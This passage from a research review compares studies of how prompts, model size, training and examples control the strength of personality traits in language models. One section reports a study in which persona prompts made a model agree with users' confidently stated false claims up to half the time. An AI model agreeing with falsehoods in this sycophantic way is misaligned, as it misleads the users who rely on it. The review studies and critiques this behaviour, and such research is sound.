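| Zhou and colleagues | Six, including GPT-4 | Phrases tuned to each model | 10 | LLM judge | GPT-4 missed by 0.45 to 0.79 of a level |
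| *From Words to Widgets* | Qwen3-8B | Settings such as "2/7" | 7 | LLM judge | Ratings rose 0.32 points per step |
| Tabach | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Degree words, no persona | 6 | Share of working time | Rho of 0.845, but five distinct answers |
| *Stable Personas* | Several, including Claude | Descriptions of symptoms | 3 | LLM judges | Averages of 0.35, 15.6 and 20.0 out of 36 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Example statements with degree words | 5 | Emotion named by LLM judge | Range of 12 to 62 points, depending on wording |
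| Fitz and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4.1 | "Extremely" or "neither" with adjectives | 3 | Questionnaire | Scores mostly near 1, 3 and 5 |
| Miehling and colleagues | Six small models | Growing list of principles | Varied | Yes/no questions | Larger shifts down than up |

Adjectives did best and percentages worst, but the models and tests changed along with the wording.

### Size within a model family

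Comparisons within a family best show the effect of size, because the models share much of their training. In the Flan-PaLM, Llama 2-Chat and GPT-4o families, the larger models covered more of the questionnaire scale, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Flan-PaLM's average range widened by 1.01 points between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by another 0.65 between 62 and 540 billion. When the prompt set all five traits at once, the first increase in size added 1.76 points and the second only 0.15. On that harder task, Llama 2-Chat gained 0.55 points between 7 and 13 billion parameters, but only 0.08 between 13 and 70 billion.

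Serapio-García and colleagues attribute larger models' advantage to a greater capacity for attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on different parts of a prompt. If that were the whole explanation, the largest Flan-PaLM's lead should have grown when the prompt specified five traits.

Some of the improvement may also come from more consistent questionnaire answers. Scores for the same trait on two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.59 in Llama 2-Chat 7B and 0.82 in the two larger versions. In Flan-PaLM 8B, the correlation was above 0.80 for neuroticism but below 0.40 for openness. A model that answers questionnaires inconsistently will appear to express a narrow range of a trait even if its writing varies more.

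Fitz and colleagues used the same adjectives on newer models, with "extremely" for the low and high levels and a "neither" wording for medium. Adding the changes they report to the default scores gives these results for two sizes of Llama 3:

| Trait | 8B, default | 8B, low / medium / high | 70B, default | 70B, low / medium / high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.71 | 1.40 / 3.12 / 4.73 | 3.75 | 1.10 / 3.00 / 4.90 |
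| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 1.28 / 3.12 / 4.88 | 3.88 | 1.02 / 3.00 / 5.00 |
| Extraversion | 3.57 | 1.20 / 2.98 / 4.93 | 3.25 | 1.00 / 3.00 / 5.00 |
| Agreeableness | 4.03 | 1.47 / 3.38 / 4.78 | 4.15 | 1.33 / 3.00 / 4.97 |
| Neuroticism | 2.82 | 1.32 / 3.03 / 3.80 | 2.66 | 1.20 / 3.00 / 4.80 |

The larger model came closer to both ends of the scale on every trait, and its average range was 3.80 points, compared with 3.29 for the 8B model. The biggest difference was in high neuroticism, where the 8B model scored only 3.80.

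The medium scores probably come from a shortcut rather than precise control. When the prompt asked GPT-4.1 for medium openness and mentioned no other trait, all five of its Big Five scores moved to about 3.0. Its psychopathy score on a separate questionnaire also rose to about 3.0, from 1.33. The "neither" wording in the prompt seems to have led the model to pick the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", for almost every statement. The middle level of the original nine-level scale uses similar wording, so it may have the same problem.

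In Xiao and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B followed traits more closely than the smaller Qwen3-4B but also exaggerated them more.

### Differences between unrelated models

Fitz and colleagues argue that more capable models respond more to personality prompts because "smarter models are better actors". This is their interpretation of a few results. They didn't test how responsiveness varies with a measure of capability, and their five models don't line up neatly:

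| Model | Average range between low and high requests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.87 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.15 |

DeepSeek-V3 is much more capable than Llama 3 8B, yet its scores moved less.

The effects on other tests are mixed too. GPT-4.1 was the most sensitive to a request for low conscientiousness, which fits the claim. But a request for high extraversion lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, by 4.6 points, compared with 6.8 for Llama 4 and 9.4 for Llama 3. A request for high neuroticism also lowered GPT-4.1's ethics scores much less than Llama's. These tests measure side effects of a persona, so a small change could mean that the model did not fully adopt the persona or that it did so without its other answers getting worse.

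Size explains even less when the models come from different developers. In Chen and Pan's study, gpt-5-mini clearly outperformed Qwen3-14B with one of the two prompts but not the other. In Fu and colleagues' study, only the two largest models ignored every assigned personality type.

Results from written posts are similar. The average rho between requested level and estimated personality was 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 0.68 for Flan-PaLM 540B. Mixtral, which uses only 12.9 billion parameters for each token, reached 0.81. On openness, rho was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for Flan-PaLM, so Flan-PaLM's weak result doesn't reflect a general limit of adjective prompts. But even with a rho of 0.82, the higher of two neighbouring requested levels produces the higher estimate only about 65% of the time, if the levels are equally spaced.

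### Post-training and the alignment floor

Post-training might make graded requests easier to follow, because it teaches a model to obey instructions, or harder, because it strengthens the default persona. The nine-level experiments don't show which, because Serapio-García and colleagues didn't give graded prompts to base models, whose questionnaire answers were too unreliable to show a change in personality. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models and found greater collapse in the instruction-tuned ones, but they varied the number of attributes in a persona, not the strength of a trait.

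Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Floor*, instead compared two finished models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite, which they describe as strongly and weakly aligned. They gave each model six personas, one high in each Big Five trait and one sceptic. A user then confidently stated something false, and the model either corrected the claim or agreed with it. The table shows how often it agreed:

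| Persona | Nova Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 50% | 15% |
| Open | 45% | 15% |
| Neurotic | 45% | 20% |
| Conscientious | 40% | 15% |
| Agreeable | 35% | 15% |
| No persona | 30% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 15% |

Zhang and colleagues call the minimum alignment a model keeps under any persona its "alignment floor". They count the floor as high if the model's highest and lowest rates across personas differ by less than 10 points. Each rate comes from 20 questions, so each answer is worth 5 points and a model meets this threshold only if its best and worst personas differ by at most one answer.

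The evidence that personas made Nova more sycophantic is weaker than Zhang and colleagues' 3.1% figure suggests. That figure is the probability that all five trait personas would raise the sycophancy rate by chance if each were a separate coin flip. But they compared all five with the same 20 answers from the model without a persona, so the comparisons aren't independent. If the personas had no effect, the rate without one would still be the lowest of the six about one time in six, ignoring ties. Nova and Claude Sonnet also differ in more than alignment training. Claude Sonnet is probably more capable, and a model that is more confident about the facts may be more likely to correct a user.

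Claude described itself differently under different persona prompts, even though its sycophancy rate stayed steady. On a ten-statement questionnaire, the extraverted prompt raised its extraversion score from 3.0 to 5.0, and the agreeable prompt raised its agreeableness score from 4.0 to 5.0. Alignment training may therefore keep one behaviour stable without preventing a model from describing itself as a different character. The prompts didn't vary the degree of each persona, so the study doesn't show whether either model could express a persona more mildly.

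Training a model on a trait doesn't necessarily make the trait's intensity controllable. One of Chen and Pan's comparison methods, PISF, fine-tunes a model on a trait and then prompts it. Its average r on Qwen3-14B was −0.02, no better than prompts alone.

### Adverbs, numbers, descriptions and examples

A comparison of two studies suggests that adjectives can change a trait when a numeric score does not. Cho and Cheong's simple prompt defined openness in one sentence and gave it a score, but the score had no detectable effect on Llama3-8B. The adjectives that Fitz and colleagues used moved openness from 1.40 to 4.73 in what appears to be the same model. The studies used closely related questionnaires, one with 120 statements and the other with 300. However, the prompt with the score also set four other traits, which could have weakened its effect on openness.

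Longer descriptions had no consistent advantage over short ones, either with Cho and Cheong's numbers or with Chen and Pan's percentages.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison, using emotions instead of personality traits. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a bare instruction, a paragraph describing the emotion, or a list of example statements. An LLM judge then recorded how often the answers showed the requested emotion:

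| Prompt | No degree word | High intensity requested |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 74.6% | 77.5% |
| Description | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Examples | 84.6% | 87.3% |

Switching from the bare instruction to examples added 10 points, while asking for high intensity added only about 3 points in every format. The format of a prompt can therefore matter more than the intensity it asks for, at least for whether a judge recognizes the emotion.

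Examples also tend to push a trait to its extreme. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues used them to make a model extraverted, nearly all its answers to questions about everyday situations received the maximum score of 5. This helps a developer who wants a strongly extraverted model, but making a model mildly extraverted would probably require examples of mild extraversion, which the experiment didn't test.

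Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared examples with fine-tuning and activation steering on two small models. Their prompt showed answers typical of all five traits and then told the model to adopt one of them "strongly and clearly". A classifier measured how much more successfully the model showed the trait than it did by default, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase:

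| Trait | Gemma 2 2B, examples | Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning | Gemma 2 2B, steering | Llama 3 8B, examples | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

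Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives the strongest results, but its lead comes entirely from agreeableness. Averaged over the other four traits, examples did slightly better than fine-tuning in both models. The classifier may also have favoured fine-tuning, because it came from the same earlier project as the fine-tuning data.

Steering was the weakest method on every trait and did the most damage to other abilities. It lowered Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by as much as 45 percentage points, while using examples lowered it by 6 to 8 points. These results don't contradict the evidence that steering can adjust a trait more smoothly, because Handa and colleagues tested only high levels of each trait. But they show that steering can be a poor choice when a developer simply wants a strong trait.

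Another way to vary intensity is to change how much the prompt says about a trait. In the 2024 experiments by Miehling and colleagues, the prompt began "You abide by the following principles" and listed one or more, such as "I like pushing people around". The model then answered yes or no to whether it would say other statements. More principles usually shifted the answers further, but not always, and Phi-3-medium was especially irregular. The more advanced models changed most with the first few principles and then levelled off, so the length of the list would be a poor control for intensity.

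### Ceilings and floors

Besides the lack of a shared scale and the tendency to fall back to the default persona, a third proposed cause of poor control is that some traits are already near their limit. If a model is already very agreeable, prompts for "more agreeable" and "much more agreeable" may both take it to the maximum.

Miehling and colleagues built this problem into their measure, which compares the shift with the whole range between a model that always answers against the trait and one that always answers for it:

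Upward steerability = (distance from default to maximum − distance from prompted result to maximum) / full range

Downward steerability uses the minimum instead. With a single principle in the prompt, these were the average results for personality traits:

| Model | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 |
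| Phi-3-mini | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.23 | 0.45 |

Lack of room could explain much of the imbalance in Llama 3 8B. To move down by 0.66 on average, it must have started at least that far above the minimum, which leaves at most 0.34 of the range above its starting point. Granite 13B's shifts in both directions add up to only 0.33, leaving two-thirds of the range unused, so lack of room can't explain its results. The main cause there was either resistance to the prompts or too little ability to interpret them.

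The evidence on openness is less clear. Handa and colleagues attribute its small gains to models being open by default, and also found that the direction for openness inside the model overlapped with the one for conscientiousness. But Fitz and colleagues measured a default openness of only 3.71 in Llama 3 8B, and their prompt raised it by about a point. A classifier may rate a model's default writing as very open even when the model's self-rating is moderate, so how far a prompt can raise a trait depends partly on the test.

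A default near the maximum also doesn't prevent a model from expressing lower levels. Llama 3 70B's default agreeableness is 4.15, which leaves 0.85 points above it and more than three below. A request for 60% agreeableness falls below that default. A ceiling can explain why strong requests for a favoured trait give similar results, but not why a model confuses levels in the middle.

One proposed obstacle to raising neuroticism through prompts is that safety training holds the score near the bottom of the scale, but the evidence for this is inconsistent. All five models in Fitz and colleagues' study started between 2.47 and 2.85, fairly close to the midpoint, and prompts for extreme neuroticism raised four of them to at least 4.67. Llama 3 8B reached only 3.80 on the questionnaire, but with examples in the prompt it achieved almost the largest possible gain on Handa and colleagues' classifier.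 Prompts may make this model write anxiously more easily than they make it rate itself as anxious.

The wording of prompts may explain other failures. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Nova's neuroticism score fell from 2.0 to 1.0 under a prompt meant to raise it. The prompt described someone "cautious and risk-aware" who considers edge cases, which could equally describe a calm engineer. Claude refused to complete the questionnaire under the same prompt, replying that AI doesn't have human personality traits. The refusal is clearer evidence that post-training interferes with the prompt, though Claude was rejecting the test as well as the trait.

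The questionnaire can also limit how strong a trait appears. Llama 3 70B already scored the maximum of 5.00 for conscientiousness and extraversion, so the test couldn't measure a stronger version of either trait.

### Missing comparisons

None of the graded studies compared here ran the same test on several sizes of a current model family. The nine-level experiments come closest, but they used older models (PaLM, Llama 2 and GPT-4o). Researchers have tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family from 2025, but not all with the same kind of prompt. They used percentages on the 14B model, settings out of seven on the 8B model, and whole personality profiles on the 4B and 32B models. Running one set of prompts on all four would show whether larger models separate neighbouring levels better or only widen the gap between the extremes.

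A fair test of prompt style would change only the wording and keep the same model and measure. It would request the same levels with adverbs, numbers, percentages, descriptions and graded examples, and have people or a validated judge rate the texts. It should also include levels around the midpoint, where a "neither" prompt can produce a perfect questionnaire score without a recognizable persona.

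To test the effect of training, researchers could give graded prompts to versions of one model from successive stages of post-training. Olmo-3-7B, which Kumar and colleagues used to study advice, has publicly available versions from several stages. Researchers would measure each version's default and its response to every prompt level. They would have to score text the models write, because the earliest versions may not answer questionnaires reliably.
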